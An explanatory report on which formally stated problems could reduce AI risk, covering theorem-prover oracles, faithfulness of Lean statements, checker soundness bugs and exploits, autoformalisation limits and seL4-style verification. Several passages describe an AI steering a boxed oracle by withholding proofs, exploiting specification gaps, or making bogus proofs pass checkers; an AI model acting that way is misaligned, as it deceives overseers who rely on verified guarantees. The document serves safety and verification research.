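# Which formally stated problems would reduce AI risk if solved

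## The question, and how to judge an answer

A formally stated problem is a question in mathematics or computer science written so exactly that a computer can check a proposed answer. For example, "Does this program always return its list in order?" becomes a formally stated problem once "program", "list" and "order" have exact definitions. During 2026, AI systems began to solve such problems faster than people can absorb the results. Many people who build and study these systems also worry about them, because criminals can use them to break into computers and more capable systems may act against the wishes of whoever runs them. This report asks whether AI systems' ability to solve formally stated problems could help reduce these risks, and which problems people should give them.

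### A machine that only proves theorems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superhuman AI, gave a discouraging answer on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (the attempt to create AI systems that it is a good idea to run). The open problem in Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* is to describe an AI so limited that it is much safer than an unrestricted one, yet still useful enough to prevent a catastrophe. The test case is a machine that only proves theorems. People give it a theorem, and inside a shielded box it looks for a proof in higher-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. A small checking program, whose code the machine has never seen, tests the proof, outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it is not, and discards the proof, so only that digit leaves the box.

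A machine confined in this way may well have no means of harm that its builders have overlooked. But Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had stated a plan that would save the world given only a superhuman ability to tell which theorems follow from the usual axioms of set theory. Declaring that humanity should build only machines of this kind would not help, because humanity cannot coordinate well enough to keep to one kind of AI indefinitely. A machine that certifies theorems also has no obvious use that would prevent somebody else from building something more dangerous.

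The coordination argument is hard to fault within its scope, but "save the world" is a demanding standard. A theorem that closed off one common way to break into a power company's computers would be worth having even if it didn't solve Yudkowsky's larger problem.

The LessWrong forum post *A list of things I might do with a proof oracle* gives twenty uses for an imagined theorem prover. The oracle accepts a problem worded about as rigorously as one in a school mathematics olympiad, turns it into a formal statement, proves it and summarises the proof for human readers. The uses include an encryption scheme that resists quantum computers, programs whose effects stay within set limits of space and time, a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest" and, less seriously, a proof or disproof of the existence of God. The post's author doubted that formal proof was a good route to alignment,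 and wanted only to refute the claim that theorem provers would not help at all.

Commenters objected to the step in which the oracle does the formalising. One pointed out that an ordinary theorem prover receives a statement that somebody has already made formal. Another did not expect some of the uses to be "practically formalisable" without a strongly superhuman general intelligence, which assumes much more than a prover. A third observed that people had worked for years on a formal specification of just one entry, the "diamond" problem of getting an AI to pursue a goal as simple as making diamond. The author conceded most of this, and estimated that two or three of the twenty uses were practical with systems that people would build before a runaway advance in AI, "but not 0 of them".

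Two or three out of twenty is few for an oracle that the post calls godlike, but it contradicts the claim that provers are no help at all.

### What AI systems proved in 2026

The dispute had little practical importance while nobody had a superhuman prover. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with the company's Claude models, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he published the proof as 17 million lines of code rather than as a conventional paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for exact mathematical argument, and is probably longer than all the Lean code humans had ever written.

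The hypothesis was the most famous of many solved problems. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of some 4,000 open problems it had given a model, with full solutions for 63% of the 372 and special cases for another 27%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost of each at very roughly $100 to $1,000. At that price a research group can afford to try a long list of safety problems even if about ten in every eleven attempts fail, as OpenAI's figures suggest.

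Unlike the machine on Arbital, these provers are general-purpose models that write code and run for long stretches on ordinary computers, so they lack the safety that came from the shielded box. People disagree over whether such feats should reassure anyone, and Snider (2026) argues the point with his critics in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*. The doubt about usefulness applies equally to these provers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was impressed by the October results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) he knew of no direct practical implication of any of them. He expected practical value to come later, once people had understood the new ideas. Anyone who wants a particular benefit sooner has to choose a problem whose solution would provide it.

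### Statements, proofs and assumptions

Take a program called `sort`, which is meant to put a list of numbers into ascending order. In Lean, the claim that it works looks like this:

```
theorem sort_correct (xs : List Nat) :
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (sort xs) ∧ List.Perm (sort xs) xs
```

In words, for every list `xs` of natural numbers, the output is a rearrangement of `xs` in which no number is larger than one that comes after it. The Lean version is a formal statement, a claim in a language so exact that a program can check a proposed proof of it. A proof is a series of steps, each of which follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. Programs that check proofs are called proof assistants, and besides Lean they include Coq and Isabelle (*Automating Math*, Asterisk). In Lean, a small core called the kernel gives the final verdict. Lean's developers also recommend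 running proofs through several independent checkers, since a bug in one would hopefully be missing from the others (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

The checker tests a proof the same way whatever its source, which makes proofs attractive to request from an untrusted AI system. A dishonest or confused system can fail to produce a proof, but it can't easily get a false theorem accepted.

A formally checked proof can still prove the wrong theorem, so a careful audit checks the statement separately. A formal statement is faithful if it means what its authors and users intend. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a declaration the Lean and Mathlib communities made the day after Alpöge's release, certified both the statement and the proof. The people who had checked the 17 million lines could certify the statement quickly because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library,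 where experts in number theory had vetted it, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

The line about `sort` is also a specification, a formal statement of what a system must or must not do. Proving that a running system meets its specification takes more assumptions than proving the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Proving something about a program running in a bank also requires assuming, for instance, that the processor behaves as its manual describes and that nobody has altered the memory.

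A comment on the forum post *Why theorems* describes how an AI could turn out unsafe even though every step of its safety proof is valid. In the comment's hypothetical example, a team proves that its training process will yield an AI that accepts correction, and a checker accepts the proof. The proof assumes that the network changes smoothly, but real training moves in small jumps. At a point where the path could go either way, a jump carries the network to the wrong side. Another commenter thought imperfect assumptions were tolerable, because a proof that software is safe in a world of Newtonian physics would, depending on the details, give good evidence that it is safe in ours. *Why theorems* offers a formulation compatible with both views. Such a theorem has the form "if A, then this system is safe", and it is most useful when we have much more confidence in A than we initially had in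 the system's safety.

### Four kinds of solution

A proof shows that a statement holds in every case the statement covers. In safety work, the statement might be that no sequence of inputs makes a certain program reveal a secret key.

A refutation shows that a statement is false, often by a single counterexample. In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Refutations are common. By mid-October 2026, people or machines had resolved 576 of Erdős's problems, including 336 by proof and 139 by disproof (Willems, *Erdős problems in the AI era*). A refutation is very useful to someone who is about to rely on the claim, but it can be a disaster for those who already do, for example if the claim is that nobody can break a cipher in use.

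A construction is an object with a required property. A Hadamard matrix, for example, is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 formal statements from Google DeepMind and several universities, lists the 668 by 668 grid as the smallest open case. A computer could check a proposed grid almost at once by comparing its rows, so whoever finds one need not explain how. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* is a benchmark of 50 unsolved problems chosen with this sort of automatic check in mind.

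A user could construct a suitable grid even with the one-digit machine on Arbital. The user would ask it to prove that such a grid exists with a 1 in the top left corner, fix that entry according to the reply, then ask about the next entry, and so on. The grid would be complete after 446,224 questions. Yudkowsky's example therefore understates how useful it is to know what is provable. It may also overstate the safety of the box, since a machine that withheld some of its proofs could steer which grid came out, and this might matter if the output were a computer program instead.

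Algorithms and protocols are procedures. The claim about an algorithm usually includes a bound on how many steps it takes. A protocol is a set of rules for several parties, and the claim about it has to hold even when some of them cheat. A bound can make an algorithm look more useful than it is. For example, one of OpenAI's October results is an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing. Its running time grows very slightly more slowly than the standard method's, but Aaronson did not expect anyone to deploy it soon.

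### Five questions for every candidate

1. Can anyone state the problem formally?
2. Is the statement faithful?
3. Is the missing proof what blocks progress, or is it engineering, cost or politics?
4. Would the people who create the risk use the result?
5. What harmful uses would the result also open?

Most entries on the proof-oracle list fail because they aren't formally stated. One is the question of which social structure best avoids conflicts of interest in large organisations, and no one has definitions that would turn this into mathematics. Stating a problem precisely takes work even in pure mathematics. Erdős left some of his problems ambiguous, and Thomas Bloom, who curates them online, had to settle on the most sensible version, according to Quanta Magazine. A commenter on *Why theorems* thought that formulating the right theorem about AI was probably harder than proving it, and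 this view has become more plausible now that proofs are easier to produce.

Faithfulness can fail even when a statement sounds exact. *A list of things I might do with a proof oracle* includes a request for an encryption scheme. A commenter replied that he already had one that was unbreakable even with infinite computing power. His scheme was the one-time pad, which mixes each message with a random key of the same length. It is perfectly secure but mostly impractical, because both parties must first share the whole key in secret, and the request had not ruled this out. Another entry defines an AI as aligned if simulated humans, given unlimited time to study the world it made, would agree that it was. An objector raised "siren worlds", which appeal to anyone who inspects them but are bad. The author answered that these arise only under intense optimisation pressure. But a superhuman search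 for anything that meets the definition would apply that pressure, so the objection seems to stand.

It is easy to forget to ask whether the proof is the bottleneck, because a missing theorem is so visible. One commenter on *Why theorems* would happily switch on an AI that was safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) was true, even without a proof. Where people are already that sure of a claim, proving it will not change what they do. In other cases, the theorem has been available for years, but nobody has paid to build the product around it.

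The question about use comes from Yudkowsky's coordination argument. The same discussion includes a commercial example involving two blockchain platforms. Ethereum has lost hundreds of millions of dollars to hacks and security failures, yet it has not been overtaken by Cardano, a rival that a group from Ethereum's team designed with formal verification in mind. The commenter who raised the example granted that Ethereum's head start might explain this, so the case is weak evidence about the value of proofs, but it does suggest that customers will not switch for proofs alone.

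The proof-oracle list includes a result that could be used harmfully, the best possible design for an AI chip. Its author conceded that one might not want to use the design, because it would speed up AI development, but argued that it was important to know it anyway. If the design were published, people with fewer scruples could use it.

The same questions apply to the sorting program. One line can state the problem by requiring the output to be in ascending order and to be a rearrangement of the input. The line's faithfulness depends on both requirements. If it required only ascending order, a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. If it also required every number in the input to appear in the output, a program could still turn 3, 3, 1 into 1, 3. Requiring a rearrangement rules out both programs. The line still allows a program that tries one ordering after another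 until it finds the right one, and 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so a user who cares about speed needs a further clause. The line also assumes that numbers have no upper limit, which is true of Lean's natural numbers but not of the integers in a processor.

With those repairs, the specification is about as good as a specification can be, but a sorting program proven to meet it would still do nothing to reduce AI risk. Students prove sorting programs correct as an exercise, and no danger from AI persists for lack of such a proof. The maintainers of a software library might well adopt the program if it ran as fast as the old one, but they are not the people who create the risk. The program's harmful uses are negligible.

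## What a machine-checked proof establishes

The specification of a sorting program is short enough to read in a minute, and most readers would notice a mistake in it. AI systems now write millions of lines of Lean code, often to accompany a paper in English, and few people read much of either. In Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has spent years teaching mathematicians to use Lean, gives four conditions for "checked in Lean" to support a claim. The formal statement must match the informal one, and the code must compile, prove the theorem as stated, and not exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel.

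### Does the code state the right theorem?

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that is equivalent to this one:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ¬ ∃ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n ∧ a^n + b^n = c^n
```

The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but the kernel would reject any attempted proof.

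The slip is fairly harmless if someone asks an AI system for a proof, since the system will fail and people will look for the reason. It does more damage if they ask the system to prove or disprove the statement, because the system can then refute it in one line. It does the most damage in an assumption, because anything follows from a false statement. If A is false, a theorem of the form "if A, then this system is safe" holds for every system, safe or not. Rute (2025), on the Lean community's chat forum, listed contradictory assumptions before a theorem among the simple ways an AI can make a worthless proof look believable. He added that such tricks had been rare so far.

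A statement that is too weak is harder to catch, because its proof compiles. Of the 290 OpenAI results from October that come with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did so. One of these papers is about Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard thinks the corollary is impressive, but a reader who saw only "Lean code included" would have believed that Lean had checked the conjecture.

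Sometimes the statement is too long to read comfortably. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which are the indivisible building blocks of finite symmetry. Each belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. Axiom's statement file imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and the statement's meaning depends on definitions in about 5,600 of those lines. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

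That evidence is better than it sounds, though it rules out only one kind of error. If the code defined one sporadic group wrongly, so that the real group was missing from the list, the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and no proof would exist. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would leave the theorem true and easier to prove, so a successful proof would not reveal that error.

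### Does the code prove that statement?

The second question can be hard to answer, even though compiling a Lean file includes checking its proofs. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines that Claude had written in 11 days. He put the code in a sandbox, because code that compiles can also delete files, and his machine ran out of memory. He would not comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, which he managed on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

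Lean code can compile with part of the proof missing, because the placeholder `sorry` can stand in for an argument. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor shows blue tick marks beside a theorem even when an earlier result it depends on contains a `sorry`. A separate command lists every axiom behind a theorem, including the placeholder and any axiom the author has added. Rute would allow added axioms but estimated that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. A bug can also make the tick marks wrong. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a bug outside the kernel that the firm used to make a bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

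Lean's developers classify unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommend checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a short challenge file containing the theorem's statement but no proof, and the AI system submits its solution separately. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, confirms that its statement matches the challenge exactly, including every definition used, and rejects any axiom not on the permitted list. It can then pass the proof to several kernels. People need to trust only the challenge file and whatever it imports, even if the AI system writes millions of lines.

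### Bugs in the checker

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean disproof, written with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 eventually turns every starting number into 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean users define kinds of data, called types, by listing the ways to build them. Some definitions are nested, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees, and the kernel handles these by generating a simpler auxiliary type. If a parameter of the definition played no part in building the data, it dropped out of the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it. Kumar's code used an ill-formed expression as such a parameter. This let the code prove `False`,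 Lean's name for a contradiction, and hence anything else. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

Independent checkers exist to catch such errors, but the main one, nanoda, failed here. Nanoda is a kernel written separately in Rust, and a week-old version of it also accepted Kumar's proof. It inspected the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug let the expression through. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator offered no protection either. Lawrence Paulson, who first developed the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared the practice to towing a spare car that breaks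 down along with the first. De Moura replied, in effect, that the exploit had needed a different bug in each of two programs, and that an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

Paulson is right about the record, but it comes from a period when few people attacked proof assistants. AI systems have made bugs much easier to find. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found another kernel bug that July with the help of an OpenAI model. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the notes for September's release, lists three more found through adversarial testing with AI. It is harder for an attacker to find matching bugs in several current programs than to find a single bug in one.

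The better remedy is a checker with its own correctness proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is itself contradictory. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler that turns it into a running program. A second version in Rust, proved to follow the same algorithm, reduces the risk from compiler bugs because the two compilers are unlikely to share one.

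The remaining question is whether Lean's logic is consistent, meaning free of contradiction. It is consistent exactly if the usual axioms of set theory are still consistent after adding an infinite supply of certain very large sets called inaccessible cardinals. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) sharpens this known result by proving that Lean and the enlarged set theory prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Most claims about what a program does can be put in those terms. Few mathematicians expect the enlarged set theory to contain a contradiction.

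Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. A more capable system might, which is a reason to run several checkers on important proofs. Current versions of Lean are much more likely to accept a true theorem that doesn't mean what was intended than to accept a false one.

### Translation out of ordinary language

Autoformalisation is the machine translation of mathematics written in English into Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give the strongest warning about it in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In a small opening experiment, they wrote a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, wrongly factorising the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked ChatGPT to translate the argument into Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The Lean check therefore established that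 the theorem was true, but not whether the argument they had submitted was valid.

They found the same thing on a larger scale in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker, and it is proved differently. Elsewhere the code replaces a bound on the pressure with another that is hard to compare with it.

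None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows it is correct, and they do not claim that the English proof is wrong, only that it still needs referees. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) also see little doubt about the result, but they find the English version mostly incomprehensible and report that many of the paired texts in OpenAI's October release diverge.

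This is a serious loss for mathematicians who want to learn from a proof, but it matters less to someone who wants to know that a program never reveals a key. Langley (2026) writes in *We have proof automation now* that for verified software, once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters, at least in theory. A safety engineer can therefore ignore a discrepancy between the English and formal versions of a lemma, provided that nothing else relies on the English one, but can't ignore a discrepancy in the final statement.

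Bastounis and colleagues also have a theorem about translation in general. They imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, which together include every polynomial with whole-number coefficients in a fixed number of variables. The author picks one of them, pₑ, and makes this definition:

nₑ = the least n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ

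The author then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that obviously (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then nₑ doesn't exist, so rₑ is undefined and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark.

To know when to refuse, the translator must decide whether some n leaves the equation without a solution. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem, about which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, showed that for any computer program one can write a polynomial equation that has a solution at n exactly when the program halts on input n. For such an equation, the translator must decide whether the program runs forever on at least one input. This is harder than the halting problem, whether a given program halts on a given input, which Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can always answer. Even a machine that could answer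 every halting question would not always succeed. It could try inputs one by one and stop at the first on which the program runs forever, but if there were no such input, the search would never end.

Adding further alternations of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of nₑ makes the passage harder still, with no highest level. The paper measures difficulty by the number of limits, one inside another, that an algorithm must take to reach the answer. The halting problem needs one limit, the passage above needs two, and for every larger number some version of the passage needs exactly that many. A translator that always gave a correct answer would have to handle all of them. This is the exact meaning of the paper's slogan that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem".

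The theorem is correct but has limited practical reach. It concerns a translator that is not allowed to answer "I don't know" and must handle an infinite family of passages built to be undecidable. No human translator could meet that standard either. A careful one would reply that the author hasn't shown that nₑ exists, and would ask for a proof or translate the remark as a conditional. People can prove that particular programs halt despite the halting problem, and people who write a safety specification can likewise choose wording that avoids undecidable passages. The theorem gives no estimate of how often an AI system will mistranslate an ordinary sentence.

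The example does reveal a real hazard, however. With the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so nₑ does not exist. Lean's library defines the least element of an empty set of natural numbers to be 0. A naive translation therefore sets nₑ to 0 and rₑ to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra without complaint. The same kind of convention could ruin a safety claim. Suppose somebody wants to prove that a system's worst loss, over all inputs x, is at most 5, and writes:

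```
(⨆ x, loss x) ≤ 5
```

In the specification `(⨆ x, loss x) ≤ 5`, the symbol ⨆ stands for the least upper bound. When a set of real numbers has no upper bound, the library uses a default value of 0, so a system whose losses grow without limit would satisfy this specification. Writing `∀ x, loss x ≤ 5` avoids the problem, but both lines look reasonable to a reader who doesn't know the convention.

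Evidence of how often formal translations are inaccurate comes from individual cases. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Meta said it had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but a Lean user who went through them could not find an accurate one. The translations had passed Meta's faithfulness checks, which were done mainly by other AI systems. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the failure rate is probably out of date.

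### Why safety claims are harder to state

Mathematicians can usually check a formal definition against known results. For example, group theorists know the exact number of elements in the Monster, the largest sporadic group (about 8 × 10⁵³), so a formal definition that gave a different number would be provably wrong. Many other theorems in Lean's library depend on the definition of the zeta function used to state the Riemann hypothesis, and a serious error in it would have made some of them unprovable.

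A safety property has fewer such tests. Suppose a program uses a secret key to sign messages. A program that prints the key backwards would satisfy the requirement that no output contain the key. Requiring the outputs to be the same whatever the key would exclude that program, but it would also exclude every program that signs anything, because a signature has to depend on the key. About a decade after the first proposals for digital signatures, cryptographers settled on requiring, roughly, that an attacker with limited computing time, who can request signatures on messages of his choice, have only a negligible chance of forging one on a new message. Even that definition omits how long the program takes to sign, and an attacker who measures this can sometimes work out the key.

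Signatures are a favourable case because people agree on what a forgery is. They agree less on what counts as a harmless chatbot answer or as physical harm from a robot, so there is little to test a proposed definition against.

Someone may exploit a gap in a safety specification before anyone reports it. A mathematician who notices that a definition is too weak will normally tell others, but in security the first person to notice may be an attacker, who has good reason to keep quiet and will aim for the behaviour that the specification does not cover. An AI system under pressure to satisfy a specification could exploit the same gap without any ill intent.

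A test of a compression library verified in Lean shows how ordinary these omissions are. In kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, Claude ran 16 programs that fed the library malformed files about 106 million times. They found four inputs that crashed it and one memory flaw, although every theorem about the library remained true. The memory flaw was in the supporting software that runs compiled Lean code, which the proofs assumed was correct. A separate weakness let an attacker disable the library, because nobody had written a specification that forbade it.

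*The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, is a small audit of the same gap. The site, which an AI model writes, applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved. The audit also listed twenty other discrepancies. In most of these, the file proved something exact about its own definition, while the page described the real thing that the definition stood for. This is one site's audit of itself, with AI agents as the readers. Still, safety claims seem especially prone to this error, because people care about the real system but prove theorems about a model of it.

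### Ways to test a specification

One way to check a definition is to prove consequences that ought to follow from it. For example, a correct definition of a secure signature scheme should make it possible to prove that no secure scheme outputs its secret key, either as written or reversed. If the proof can't be found, something is probably wrong with the definition. Provers that cost a few hundred dollars per hard problem make it cheap to try hundreds of such consequences. But people can only test the consequences they think of. If the definition and the tests both leave out timing, the tests won't reveal the omission.

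A related method tests the statement on known cases. For example, the false version of Fermat's theorem fails when the variables are zero. The 2026 paper *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* applies this idea to translation. It combines language models with fuzz testing, which tries large numbers of generated inputs, to check whether a formula agrees with the English sentence. This can catch translations that omit part of the sentence or fit only the common cases. It can't resolve ambiguity, because one sentence may have two faithful translations, and a person has to choose between them.

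A specification should be tested on bad systems as well as good ones. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, recommends changing a constant in a finished theorem and checking whether the proof still compiles, as an easy way to find a stronger result. A similar method can expose a weak specification. The tester breaks the program on purpose, for example by making it leak one bit of the key, and runs the prover again. If the prover still succeeds, the specification does not cover that bit. This works well for software, where everyone agrees what counts as broken, but it would work much less well for a property like "harmless".

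Two teams can also formalise the same English requirement independently and ask a prover whether their versions are equivalent. This is itself a formal problem, so AI systems can work on it. If the versions differ, the teams can look at a counterexample, a concrete situation where the two disagree, and decide which version they meant. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially when both teams used the same AI model or textbook, because they may have made the same mistake. Similarly, the checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's official kernel in July because its author had ported that part of the code.

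The remaining approach is to keep the trusted definitions few and have people read them. Experts can read them before anyone has a proof, as they can with the Riemann hypothesis. Avigad and colleagues want a carefully made library covering all of mathematics, and they fear that a rush to formalise everything will produce code that nobody uses. A comparable library for security would need standard definitions of a program, a processor and an attacker. But a definition of a real processor runs to many thousands of lines, and its readers must compare it with a chip whose design the manufacturer may keep secret.

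## Software and sandboxes proved secure

Real processors are hard to describe exactly, but people have proved theorems about software that runs on them. The best-studied example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel divides a computer's memory and processing time among all the other programs, so one bug in it can defeat every protection built on it. seL4's developers proved in Isabelle that the kernel meets its specification. According to Heiser (2026), seL4 now runs in systems whose failure would threaten security or safety.

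### From specification to code

Suppose a program copies incoming messages into a block of memory 64 bytes long. If it writes past the end of the block, the sender of a long message may be able to take control of the program. A tester would try messages of many lengths, while a prover looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. Let i be the number of bytes copied so far. If the program writes a byte only when i < 64, and then adds 1 to i, the statement i ≤ 64 is an invariant and no write falls outside the block. The proof covers messages of every length. If the programmer had forgotten the test, the proof would fail at the faulty step, where the program writes the byte.

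A kernel needs a much fuller specification. The one for seL4 describes what the kernel should do in every situation, for instance when one program sends another a message. The developers proved that the C code follows it by a method called refinement. Write R(a, c) when a state a of the specification and a state c of the code describe the same situation. For every step c → c′ that the code can take, they proved:

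if R(a, c) and c → c′, then for some a′, a → a′ and R(a′, c′)

Since the starting states match, every state the code can reach matches one the specification allows. If the specification never lets one program write to another's memory, the code never does either.

The developers then proved security properties of this kind. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the main ones. A policy lists what each component of a system may do to the others. Authority confinement means that no component gains a power the policy doesn't give it. Integrity means that no component can change data without permission under the policy, and confidentiality means that no component can learn about another without permission. For one family of ARM processors, automatic tools also checked the compiled program against the C code, so users don't have to trust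 the compiler.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that it verified 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C in the original kernel. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, new research and new tools. At that rate, a program of ten million lines would take more than 30,000 person-years.

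seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* also lists the conditions the proofs depend on. About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel must be correct. The hardware must match the formal model and be free of tampering. Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved. The developers regard the list as a benefit, because a sceptic can inspect a few specific points instead of thousands of lines of code. That is fair, but the assumption about devices is a serious one for AI. The chips that run large models read and write memory directly, so their drivers would need a proof too. In *flexHEG*, a talk on securing AI hardware, Davidad said that verified Nvidia drivers for seL4 will take a great deal of labour, some of which AI systems may already be able to do.

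### The helicopter test

The US military research agency DARPA paid for the main field test of this approach. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS, began by hiring professional hackers to attack the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the hackers soon controlled the flight computer, though Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune.

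The engineers then rebuilt the software in stages, moving the old system onto seL4, splitting it into isolated parts, and rewriting the most sensitive parts in a safer language. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, in its own partition. Only one small component could pass commands to the flight computer, and it checked that each command came from the real ground station.

The hackers had six weeks to attack the new version and failed. The organisers then gave them full control of the camera partition, along with all the code and documentation, but they could not break out of the partition. In February 2017 they tried again while the helicopter was flying with people on board. They failed again, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew.

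This is good evidence about isolation, because the attackers started with access that a real intruder would have had to gain, but it is weaker evidence about bugs. Davidad said that HACMS had shown how to build software "completely free of exploitable bugs", but *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* claims much less. Most of the helicopter's code had no proof, and the engineers expected the Linux in the camera partition to have vulnerabilities. The argument from the kernel's theorems to the safety of the whole aircraft was informal, assumed that nobody could break the encryption, and ignored radio jamming. HACMS showed that verifying a small part of a system can stop a bug elsewhere from spreading, which is useful because nobody has to verify ten million lines to get the benefit.

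### Proofs written by AI

AI systems have greatly reduced the labour of verifying software. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which language models proved 38% of the theorems sampled from a verified file system. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4.

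By July 2026 a general-purpose coding agent could prove every lemma in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) deleted the human proofs, kept the statements, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write new proofs without internet access. When the checker rejected an attempt, the model was given the error and tried again, up to 30 times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules, 79% of them at the first attempt. The run took about 380 hours of model time on a subscription, and the hardest lemma took 4.7 hours. The model also proved all 318 lemmas in a second library, where earlier AI provers had managed about one in eight.

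In this experiment, people had already chosen the definitions and broken the argument into lemmas, which is a large part of the work in a new project. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) tested something closer to a new project. A coding agent wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption algorithms and the protocol that protects web traffic, while a person supervised but wrote no code. An automatic prover discharged 49,280 proof obligations. Supervision cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand, but several critical defects escaped the proofs.

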